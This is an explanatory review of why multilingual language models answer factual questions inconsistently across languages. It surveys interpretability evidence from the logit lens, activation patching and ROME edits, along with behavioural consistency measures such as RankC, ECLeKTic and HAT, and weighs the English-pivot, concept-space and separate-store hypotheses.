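# Do multilingual language models recall facts through English? Hidden representations and inconsistent answers across languages

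## How a model recalls a fact, and three hypotheses about language

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages and can answer questions in each of them. Its training text teaches it many facts, such as capitals, birthplaces and the owners of companies. Ottawa is the capital of Canada whether the question is in English or Korean, but a model's answers to factual questions often change with the language. Researchers call this cross-lingual inconsistency. The model may never have learned the fact from its text in the second language, or it may have stored the fact but fail to produce it in that language. Researchers cannot tell from the outputs alone which of these happened, so much of the research examines the numbers that the model computes between the question and the answer.

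Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Lost in Multilinguality* using Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They asked it in Chinese for the capital of Canada, and it answered 多伦多 (Toronto). But when they converted the contents of its middle layers into words, they found the English word "Ottawa". Some layers later, the wrong answer had replaced the right one.

English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens and Chinese 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). Given this imbalance, the model may have looked up the answer in English and then mistranslated it, but other explanations fit the same observation. Understanding why requires knowing what a middle layer contains and how researchers extract a word from it.

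### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Llama-2 and nearly all related models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries in Llama-2). A long name may take several tokens, so the first token of an answer may be only "Wash" for "Washington". The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest Llama-2 has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the largest has 80 layers and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers.

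Each layer adds something to each vector. The vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state; papers also say "latent" or "residual stream". Writing h(i, j) for the hidden state at position i after layer j, the update is

h(i, j) = h(i, j − 1) + a(i, j) + m(i, j)

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward module). Attention brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. The MLP works on one position at a time. Since no position can draw on tokens that come after it, everything the model needs for its answer has to reach the last token of the prompt.

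At the end, the model turns the last token's hidden state h into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(U h)

U is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of h and a token's row is that token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token is therefore likely when h points in roughly the direction of its row. (Models also rescale h before multiplying it by U, which the formula leaves out.) In the Canada example, the first piece of 多伦多 had the highest score after the final layer.

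The logit lens applies the same formula at an earlier layer: p(j) = softmax(U h(j)). This is possible because hidden states have the same length in every layer. The result is a list of the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Wang and colleagues obtained "Ottawa" this way. The lens shows only the part of a hidden state that lines up with rows of U, so it misses any other information in the state.

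Activation patching changes a hidden state instead of reading it. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt S and saves its hidden states. They then run it on a target prompt T, replace the state at token position i and layer j with the saved one, h_T(i, j) ← h_S(i, j), and let the remaining layers run. If the output changes, the later layers use something that differs between the two states.

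The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch can reveal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in a state from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so a shift in the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" shows where the model represents the landmark. Patching in a state from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language. The second comparison matters most here because it tests whether a hidden state formed in one language is useful in another.

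### How recall works on English prompts

Researchers who study recall usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the answer. The first detailed accounts of how models do this were based on English prompts and English-centred models.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They ran each prompt three times. In the ordinary run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which largely removed the information about the subject. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the ordinary run. Over 1,000 facts,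 the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of them. It was surprising that one position in the middle of the network could recover almost half the loss, whereas a strong effect at the very end of the prompt, just before the answer, was expected. At the subject's last token, most of the recovery came from the MLPs, whose effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

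From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs work like a lookup table, taking in a vector that identifies the subject and returning stored properties of the subject. Restoring a state is weak evidence about storage because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a clean state at one layer already contains the results of clean computation in all earlier layers. So Meng and colleagues also rewrote the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one MLP layer so that the vector for "Space Needle" retrieves, for example, "Paris". The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the facts in a standard test, but plain fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so the argument for ROME depends on its edits carrying over to rephrased questions without changing unrelated facts. Even successful edits don't establish where a fact is stored, because Hase and colleagues (2023) later found that editing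 layers other than those identified by tracing can also change the fact.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves through a model to produce the answer, whereas Meng and colleagues looked for where facts are stored. They studied GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Their account has three steps.

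The first step is subject enrichment, in which the hidden state at the subject's last token accumulates attributes of the subject over the early and middle layers. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this hidden state and measured what share of the top 50 words also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose towards 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. Enrichment happens before the model has identified which attribute the prompt calls for.

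That information reaches the last token from the words other than the subject ("is owned by"), a step called relation propagation. To find the layers involved, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to those words over a few layers at a time. Blocking it in the critical layers lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%.

The model extracts the answer in still later layers, where the last token draws on the enriched subject. Blocking that link cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top word in the update that attention wrote to the last token in at least one layer. At that point, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state. Attention therefore picks out one of the subject's many attributes rather than passing on the most prominent one.

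This is a good account, but its evidence is narrow. It covers only successful recall and relies on the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues themselves regard as an approximation that is worse in early layers. It may also depend on the model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B followed the familiar pattern, with early MLPs contributing most at the subject. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, but cutting them out of the restored run had almost none. Choe and colleagues attributed this discrepancy to a flaw in the cutting method and relied on a third test, which again favoured attention.

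Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested the three steps on three multilingual models and found that much of the English account carries over, with some differences, including a larger role for late MLPs. The English account doesn't cover a change of language, because a model that answers an English question with an English word never needs one. If a model recalls "Ottawa" in some other form and must write 渥太华, it needs a further step, conversion, in which late layers turn an answer the model already represents into a word of the prompt language. Wang and colleagues call this "language transition". The hypotheses below differ on whether models work this way and on what form the answer has before conversion.

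### Three hypotheses

Under the most literal hypothesis, the lexical English pivot, the model translates the question into English words, recalls the answer in English and translates it back. This is somewhat plausible, because prompting methods that explicitly translate a question into English often improve a model's answers, and a model trained mostly on English might have learned to do the same internally. The idea also appears outside research. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2023 news report according to which the machine thinks in English and translates the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. In the Canada example, the model would translate 加拿大 as "Canada", recall "Ottawa", and then make an error when translating "Ottawa" back into Chinese.

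Wendler and colleagues prefer a different explanation of their results, in which the middle layers work in a concept space that leans toward English. These layers would represent meanings that all languages share, without needing an English word as an intermediate step. The logit lens would still show English because it can only return words, and the model has trained on so much English text that the English word for a concept lies closest to it. "Ottawa" would then be the nearest label for a state that represents the city itself. Wendler and colleagues still reasonably call English a pivot in a semantic sense, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that the model translates into English internally.

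Under the hypothesis of separate stores, a model holds a fact in different parameters for different languages. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one end of a range. At the other end is a single shared representation that the model decodes into each language. If the stores are separate, Llama-2's Chinese store might associate Canada with Toronto, the country's best-known city. That alone would not explain why the English "Ottawa" appears in the middle layers. Perhaps a Chinese question also activates the English store, but too weakly to decide the answer.

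The hypotheses lead to different expectations for four kinds of evidence:

| | Logit lens in the middle layers | Patching a hidden state from one language into another | Editing a fact in one language | Fact learned in only one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical English pivot** | English answer first, whatever the prompt language | Works; states from English prompts should serve best | New answer appears in all languages | Available everywhere if learned in English; otherwise only if training also stored it in English form |
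| **English-leaning concept space** | English answer often first, as the nearest word | Works; the source need not be English | New answer appears in all languages | Available everywhere, whichever language it came from |
| **Separate stores** | Answer in the prompt language, with no regular English stage | Fails, or brings the source language along | New answer stays in the edited language | Available in that language only |

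These hypotheses are simplified, and they assume that conversion works. If it fails, a shared fact can look like a missing one. The logit lens is poor at telling a lexical pivot from an English-leaning concept space, since "Ottawa" ranks first in both cases, so telling them apart depends mostly on patching. Edits are better suited to testing whether languages share a stored fact. Ifergan and colleagues proposed them for this purpose because agreement between languages proves little. A model can give the same right answer in French and in Hebrew from two unconnected copies of the fact. A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. ROME uses the subject's hidden state to locate its edit in the weights, and if "Canada" and 加拿大 still have different states at the edited layer, the edit may not change the answer to the Chinese question even though both names normally lead to the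 same stored fact.

The hypotheses are also compatible with one another. Two of them concern the form of hidden states, while separate stores concern the parameters, so a model could store a fact separately for two languages and still pass through English-leaning states before each answer. It could also store some facts in a form all languages share, such as a famous capital, and others in only one language, such as the mayor of a small town. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) provides early evidence of such variety. It covers 53 languages in multilingual BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in text, and reports three patterns, which it labels language-independent, cross-lingual shared and cross-lingual transferred. Even a single wrong answer can have more than one cause. Llama-2 could have reached "Ottawa" through states that all languages share,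 then written "Toronto" because of an association it learned only from Chinese text.

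## Behavioural measurements: how often answers differ between languages

Behavioural measurements use only a model's outputs. They are the only evidence that outside researchers can collect on closed models such as GPT-5, because those researchers cannot read the hidden states. The results are easy to misread, because the amount of measured inconsistency depends on how researchers count it.

### Overlap between correct answers

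The simplest method is to ask a model the same questions in two languages, then divide the number of facts it gets right in both by the number it gets right in at least one. Jiang and colleagues applied this ratio to multilingual BERT in 2020, according to *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023). The highest overlap, between English and Dutch, was only 34%.

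However, the ratio depends heavily on accuracy. If a model knows 90 of 100 facts in English and 60 in Korean, the overlap is at most 60/90 = 0.67, which occurs when all 60 Korean facts are among the 90 English ones. If knowing a fact in one language has no bearing on knowing it in the other, the model would be right in both languages on 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 facts and right in at least one on 90 + 60 − 54 = 96, which gives 54/96 = 0.56. The ratio therefore differs by only about 0.1 between complete nesting and complete independence.

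Overlap alone therefore does not show whether a model stores facts separately for each language or in one shared store. If the model knew 90 of 100 facts in each language and the two sets were independent, the overlap would be 81/99 = 0.82, well above the 0.67 for perfectly nested knowledge. Facts also differ in difficulty. A model with separate stores would probably still know the capital of France in both languages, because texts in both languages mention it often.

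### Rankings of candidate answers

Overlap also ignores wrong answers that agree. A model that answers "Toronto" in both English and Korean is consistent, and the mistake may even come from a shared representation. Qi and colleagues designed RankC (Ranking-based Consistency) to count such cases. Each question comes with a fixed list of about ten candidate answers, translated into every language, and the model's probabilities put them in order. For a question with N candidates, the score is

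consistency = Σ w(j) × P@j, summed over j = 1 to N

P@j = (candidates that appear in the top j in both languages) / j

w(j) = e^(N − j) / Σ e^(N − k), with the sum over k = 1 to N

RankC is the average of this score over all questions. The weights w(j) add up to 1 and fall quickly, so agreement at the top counts most. Suppose the model ranks three candidates Ottawa, Toronto, Montreal in English but Toronto, Ottawa, Montreal in Chinese. The top choices differ, so P@1 is 0. The top two contain the same cities in both languages, as do the top three, so P@2 and P@3 are both 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score for this question is 0.33.

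RankC is only partly independent of accuracy, although Qi and colleagues intended it to measure consistency separately. With ten candidates, first place carries 63% of the weight, so a model that ranks the right answer first in both languages scores at least 0.63 on that question, even if it learned the fact separately in each language. Two random orderings would score about 0.16 on average.

The 2023 scores are now mostly of historical interest. BLOOM-3b, an open model from 2022, averaged 25% across pairs drawn from 17 languages, and a fivefold increase in model size within the BLOOM family added only about two percentage points. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still use the same RankC formula.

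This work also raised the question of why some pairs of languages agree more than others. In tests with 53 languages, RankC correlated at 0.61 to 0.74 with the share of tokens that two languages have in common, but only at 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely related they are. Qi and colleagues suggested that facts may spread between languages in a shallow way, through shared pieces of words. They also used ROME to change six facts in BLOOM-3b in English, choosing names with the same tokens in every language they tested. After they changed Steve Jobs's employer from Apple to Microsoft, the model also ranked "Microsoft" above "Apple" in Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high RankC scores with English. In Hungarian and Greek, which had low scores, it still ranked "Apple" higher. Shared tokens in the names were therefore not enough to transfer the edit, although the test covered only six facts in one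 model.

### Distances between repeated answers

Models now usually answer in free text, and they may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, therefore compared how often each answer appeared. The baseline covers four open models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions come from a corrected selection of Wang and colleagues' KLAR dataset and cover seven relations in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.8 and ten times at 1.2; temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.

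Manev rejected lists of candidates because choosing from a list tests recognition rather than recall. Exact matching of free answers was no better, since it would treat "Schauspielerin" and "actress" as different occupations. Instead, GPT-5.1 extracted each answer and put it into a standard English form. The counts then give a distribution of answers for each language, and the Jensen–Shannon distance compares two such distributions, P and Q:

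D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)] ), where M = (P + Q)/2

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common, and it rises steeply at first. If a model answers "Ottawa" ten times out of ten in English, but nine times in Korean and "Toronto" once, the distance is 0.23. If the Korean answers are eight "Ottawa" and two "Toronto", it is 0.33.

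Across the four models, Spanish and Swedish were the closest pair, with a mean distance of 0.126, and Bulgarian and Korean were the furthest apart, at 0.282. The differences between relations were larger:

| Relation | Mean distance between languages |
|---|---|
| Capital | 0.125 |
| Religion | 0.363 |
| City of origin | 0.397 |
| Occupation | 0.405 |

Much of this may not be error. Manev deliberately included subjects with several correct answers, such as people with more than one citizenship, and a person can also have several occupations. A change from "Christianity" to "Catholicism" can also increase the distance, even though the two answers don't conflict. Capitals usually have one right answer, so they are a better measure of factual inconsistency, and their distance is the lowest.

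Sampling noise also contributes to the measured differences between languages. Random variation would appear at both temperatures, so finding differences at both does not show that they are systematic, contrary to Manev's argument. A more useful comparison would be the distance between two batches of ten answers in the same language, which would rarely be zero.

### Facts documented in one language

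None of these measures controls for which languages the model learned a fact in, so consistent answers may still come from separate copies of the fact, each learned in a different language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *ECLeKTic* by asking about facts that probably appear in only one language.

The dataset's 384 questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. For example, it is well known on German websites that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but there is little text about him in other languages. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators checked these and then corrected machine translations into the other 11 languages, for a total of 4,608 items.

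Goldman and colleagues call the language of the article the source language and the language of the question the target language. Overall success is the share of all items that the model answers correctly in both languages. The transfer score is the share of items answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language, so it leaves out facts the model doesn't seem to know at all.

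Newer results come from *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026). Piratla and colleagues use "transfer score" for what the original paper calls overall success, so the table follows the original paper's definitions. The values marked "about" are their overall success divided by their source accuracy.

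| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | Goldman and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | Goldman and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | Goldman and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% | about 53% | Piratla and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | about 79% | Piratla and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | about 76% | Piratla and colleagues, 2025 |
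| gpt-oss-20b | – | 53.5% | Bajpai and colleagues, 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 61% | Bajpai and colleagues, 2026 |

The three papers graded answers with different judge models, so small differences between their results mean little, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do clearly better than the best models in the original test.

Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with language, because accuracy also distorts the transfer score. A model that answers each question correctly half the time in every language has no language gap, but its transfer score is 50%, because its target answer is right only half the time when its source answer is right. If the model's success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, but were the same in every language, the score would be 67%. GPT-4o's score of 67.0% therefore does not by itself prove that there is a barrier between languages.

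Bajpai and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question ten times in each language. Their HAT (Hardness Adjusted Transfer) score is the slope of a line through zero that predicts the success rate in the target languages from the success rate in the source language. A slope of 1 means no gap. Moving from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b raised accuracy in the target languages from 18.0% to 25.4% and also raised the transfer score, but the HAT score stayed at about 0.82. The larger model answered more questions correctly but was no better at transferring facts across languages. Across 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4, accuracy in the target languages rose almost linearly with source accuracy.

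Models sometimes fail to recall facts that they contain. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Telling it to use knowledge from other languages barely changed overall success, from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised success to 41.4%, and giving the article's title raised it to 47.4%. Success reached 94.3% when they put the article's text into the prompt, which suggests that the model has difficulty recalling the fact rather than answering across languages.

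That conclusion may not hold for small models. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a document containing the fact and asked about it either in the document's language or in English. Closed models did about equally well in both cases. Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-3 8B and Aya-Expanse 8B did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when asked in English.

ECLeKTic also uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training text. If a subject has no Hebrew article, a model is less likely to have read about it in Hebrew, but it still may have. Controlled training avoids this problem, and *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a transfer score of 39.9% from English to Persian after removing the Persian text about the subjects.

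### Script and names

Facts transfer more easily between languages that share a script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, Goldman and colleagues found transfer scores from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian. The 100% score is based on at most 16 questions, but other scores show the same pattern. Facts transferred between Indonesian and the European languages about as easily as among the European languages themselves. Indonesian isn't related to German or French, but all of these languages use the Latin alphabet. Transfer also depends on direction. Facts from Hindi articles had an average transfer score of 78.6%, while facts from other languages averaged 59.6% when the question was in Hindi.

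Names seem to account for much of this. Piratla and colleagues translated ECLeKTic questions but left the names in the source language. This closed 60–70% of the accuracy gap for Gemini 2.0 models, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The models could evidently understand the questions in the target language, but the translated names were poor cues for the facts. This result is consistent with a shared store of facts that the model accesses through the name, as in the English account of recall, but also with separate stores for each language, since a Hindi name in a Hebrew question might activate what the model learned from Hindi.

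Whether a model answers correctly in a language depends on more than whether it has seen the name in that script. Piratla and colleagues found little relation between the number of languages in which a name appears and the number in which the model answers correctly. For example, the model correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a site in India, in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

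### Random variation as a rival explanation

Piratla and colleagues argue that when a model gives different answers in two languages, the same answer is usually the most likely in both, but its probability is lower in the target language. For example, in English a model might answer "Ottawa" 80% of the time, "Toronto" 15% and "Montreal" 5%, while in Korean the figures might be 59%, 26% and 15%. Two answers, one sampled in each language, would then match only 52% of the time, although "Ottawa" is the most likely answer in both.

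In their model, the source probabilities are softmax(α_s z) and the target probabilities are softmax(α_t z), with the same scores z but a smaller multiplier α_t. They call the resulting errors unbiased. An error is biased if the most likely answer changes, for instance to "Toronto" in Korean. Asking the same question repeatedly can distinguish the two kinds of error. With enough samples, the most common answers in the two languages will agree if the error is unbiased, whereas the disagreement will become clearer if it is biased.

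Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and language from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They turned the ECLeKTic answers into vectors with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compared the average vector for the source language with the average for all the target languages. The distance between the two averages shrank steadily as they added answers. For about 90% of questions, it ended within the range they expected from different wordings of a correct answer. A multiple-choice test with options in mixed languages gave an estimate of about 95%.

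Their accuracy figures also suggest random variation. GPT-5 answered 58.6% of items correctly in the target language, which had no Wikipedia article on the subject, but only 50.9% correctly in both that language and the source language, which had one. It therefore answered 7.7% of items correctly only in the target language. Agreement between languages also rose when the model answered more consistently in the source language, as the theory predicts.

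This is good evidence that variation matters, but the 90% is a share of all questions, including those with no gap to explain, rather than a share of the gap. GPT-5's accuracy was 6 percentage points lower in the target languages than in the source, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 11 points lower. The remaining 10% of questions could in principle produce most of either gap. Averaging over 11 target languages may also hide biases that differ between languages, such as a bias towards one wrong answer in Hebrew and another in Hindi.

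Piratla and colleagues found that their judge model made slightly more mistakes outside English, which can distort the measured gap. Questions whose answer is a year avoid this problem because a program can grade them by exact match. On these questions, after the researchers combined ten answers, the difference in accuracy between source and target was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models tested. But only about 70 of the 384 questions ask for a year, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

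Removing the randomness from the model's output does not solve the problem. The organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years that averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, it answered 1986 every time. Piratla and colleagues attribute this to a bias that temperature zero introduces. An average can also be close to the truth when individual answers are not. Some of the remaining disagreements came from mistakes in the dataset. For example, in the Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival, the festival's name translates back into English as "Rock Cellar".

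If the variance account is mostly right, it is evidence against strictly separate stores of facts for each language. A model that could not access a fact learned in Hindi when asked in Hebrew should give widely varying answers that do not centre on the right one. But Piratla and colleagues leave open why the distribution of answers is flatter in the target language. The model might recall a shared fact only weakly when the question is in Hebrew, or it might recall the fact well and sometimes fail to convert it into a Hebrew word.

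## Vocabulary readouts: the English word appears first

A model's outputs alone are not enough to distinguish weak recall from failed conversion, but the logit lens gives a rough view of the earlier steps. In models trained mostly on English, the right word tends to appear in English first, even if the prompt contains no English. Most of the experiments below use single words or ordinary sentences instead of facts, so they are better evidence of how a model represents an answer than of where it stores one.

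### From "fleur" to "花" in Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, adds a fifth French word, "fleur", and ends where its translation should go. The model correctly continues with 花. When they applied the logit lens to the prompt's last token, the middle layers of the 7B model gave the English word "flower", and 花 replaced it only towards the final layers.

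Besides translation, the study used a repetition task and a cloze task. In the repetition task, the model saw four Chinese words, each written twice, then a fifth written once, which it had to repeat. In the cloze task, it had to supply a missing word from a description, such as "ball" for something people use to play soccer and basketball. The cloze task is the closest of the three to factual recall because its prompt doesn't contain the answer in any language.

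The lens gives probabilities for single tokens, so the researchers searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that have their own token and whose English translation also has one. They found 139, mostly nouns, and could read the probabilities of each Chinese word and its English equivalent directly from the lens. Many German, French and Russian words have no token of their own, so for these languages the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. Many tokens also belong to several languages ("an" is a word in both English and French), so they left out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

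In the translation and cloze tasks, all three model sizes behaved alike. Neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply and fell again, while Chinese grew slowly and took over in the last few layers. For translation into Chinese with the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's predictions | Token energy | Dominant language |
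|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probabilities: H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), summed over all tokens t. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, entropy would be about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to random guessing. An entropy of 1–2 bits is like choosing among two to four equally likely tokens.

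The high entropy in the first 40 layers means that the lens reveals almost nothing about them. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these layers combine tokens into words and larger units of meaning, and do not yet predict the next word. If a lexical English pivot involves translating the question into English, that translation would probably happen in these early layers. So although the lens can detect an English answer at the last token, its failure to show an English question is only weak evidence that the model does not translate the question.

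The English-first pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B, and when Llama-2-7B translated words into Estonian. The exception was the Chinese repetition task, in which the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English or even before it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is shorter for words with their own token. All the Chinese words they tested had one, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words did. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation very well. Only one of 99 Estonian words had its own token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when the model only had to copy a word.

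Even so, the lens favours words with their own token. If the vocabulary lacks a Chinese character, the model has to write it as a sequence of bytes, and many other characters start with the same byte. A high probability for that first byte is therefore weak evidence of which character the model will write, whereas a high probability for "flower" is unambiguous.

The tuned lens, a more refined method, would hide the English stage that the researchers wanted to find. It adds a transformation for each layer, trained to make that layer's readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. If the middle layers contained something close to "flower" and the final answer was 花, the lens would learn to turn "flower" into 花.

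### Token energy and the concept space

These results seem to suggest that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues disagree, because the lens responds to only a small part of each hidden state, while later layers can still use the rest. To estimate how much of a hidden state h matters for the next word, they defined its token energy E:

E(h)² = [ (1/v) Σ cos²(h, u(t)) ] / [ (1/v²) Σ Σ cos²(u(s), u(t)) ]

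Here u(t) is the row of U for token t, v is the number of tokens, and the sums run over all tokens or all pairs of tokens. The cosine is 1 or −1 for two vectors on the same line and 0 for two vectors at right angles. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors, and the denominator is the average squared cosine between pairs of token vectors. A hidden state pointing in the direction of a typical token vector would have an energy of about 100%.

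In the layers where English dominates, the energy is only about 20%. The formula gives the square of E, so the average squared cosine is 4% of the value for a typical token. The lens can be almost certain of an English word even when the state is this far from the tokens, because hidden states are long vectors. In the 70B model, their length is about 90 after rescaling, and the average row of U has a length of 1.52. Suppose a state has a cosine of 0.1 with "flower" and 0 with every other token. The score for "flower" is then 90 × 1.52 × 0.1 ≈ 13.7, and all other scores are 0. After the softmax, "flower" has a probability of about 97%, even though only 1% of the state's squared length lies in that token's direction.

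Wendler and colleagues prefer an English-leaning concept space to a lexical pivot because the energy is low. A state in this space would represent the idea of a flower, together with the context and the language of the answer. They illustrate this with a globe on which the tokens lie around the equator, English on one side and Chinese on the other. The hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to all words, and moves towards the correct concept, which brings it closest to the English word. In the last layers it moves along the equator to the Chinese word.

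The best evidence for this is the timing of the change in energy. If the middle layers produced a finished English word, the energy should rise as "flower" appears. Instead it stays flat until about layer 70 and rises only when the model switches to Chinese. This is a good argument against the most literal version of the lexical pivot, but it does not show what the rest of the hidden state contains. A model that translated through English would also have to encode that the answer must be in Chinese, and this information would lower the energy too.

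### How training data determines the latent language

If English comes first only because it dominates the training text, another language should take its place in models trained on a different mix. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three models of 13 billion parameters. Llama-2's training data contained almost no Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The paper uses the term "latent language" for a language that dominates the readouts of the middle layers.

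They used 166 words and adapted the lens to words of several tokens. They read the probability of the first token at a given layer, added that token to the prompt, read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and so on, then multiplied these probabilities to get the probability of the word. This allows a much wider choice of words, but words with fewer tokens still have an advantage because each additional token makes the product smaller.

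When the task was in Japanese, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured English, and those of Swallow gave both English and Japanese. LLM-jp showed almost no English in the repetition and cloze tasks. When the task involved Chinese and French, LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese words if the answer was in Chinese and English words if it was in French.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the test to ordinary text. They hypothesized that a model represents inputs with the same meaning close together in its middle layers, whatever their language or form, and that words of the dominant training language lie closest to these representations. They gave Llama-3 8B 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. The English token was more likely from about layer 17 to layer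 31 of 32.

A broader comparison used web text to estimate how typical each token is of each language, then weighted these estimates by the lens's probabilities. The most telling result came from Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English sentences, its middle layers were closer to Chinese, and only its last layers were closer to English.

| Model | Training text | Language of the task or text | Latent language |
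|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | Japanese | English |
| Swallow 13B | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese | Mainly Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Chinese | Japanese more than English |
| LLM-jp 13B | 50% English, 50% Japanese | French | English more than Japanese |
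| Baichuan-2 7B | Mainly Chinese | English | Chinese |

So English has no special role apart from its share of the training text, and a pivot, if there is one, goes through whichever language dominates. LLM-jp's results also fit the idea that the lens finds the nearest available word, but "nearest" may partly mean similar in spelling. The Japanese and Chinese words for "principle", 原則 and 原则, share their first character, and the French "principe" shares most of its letters with "principle".

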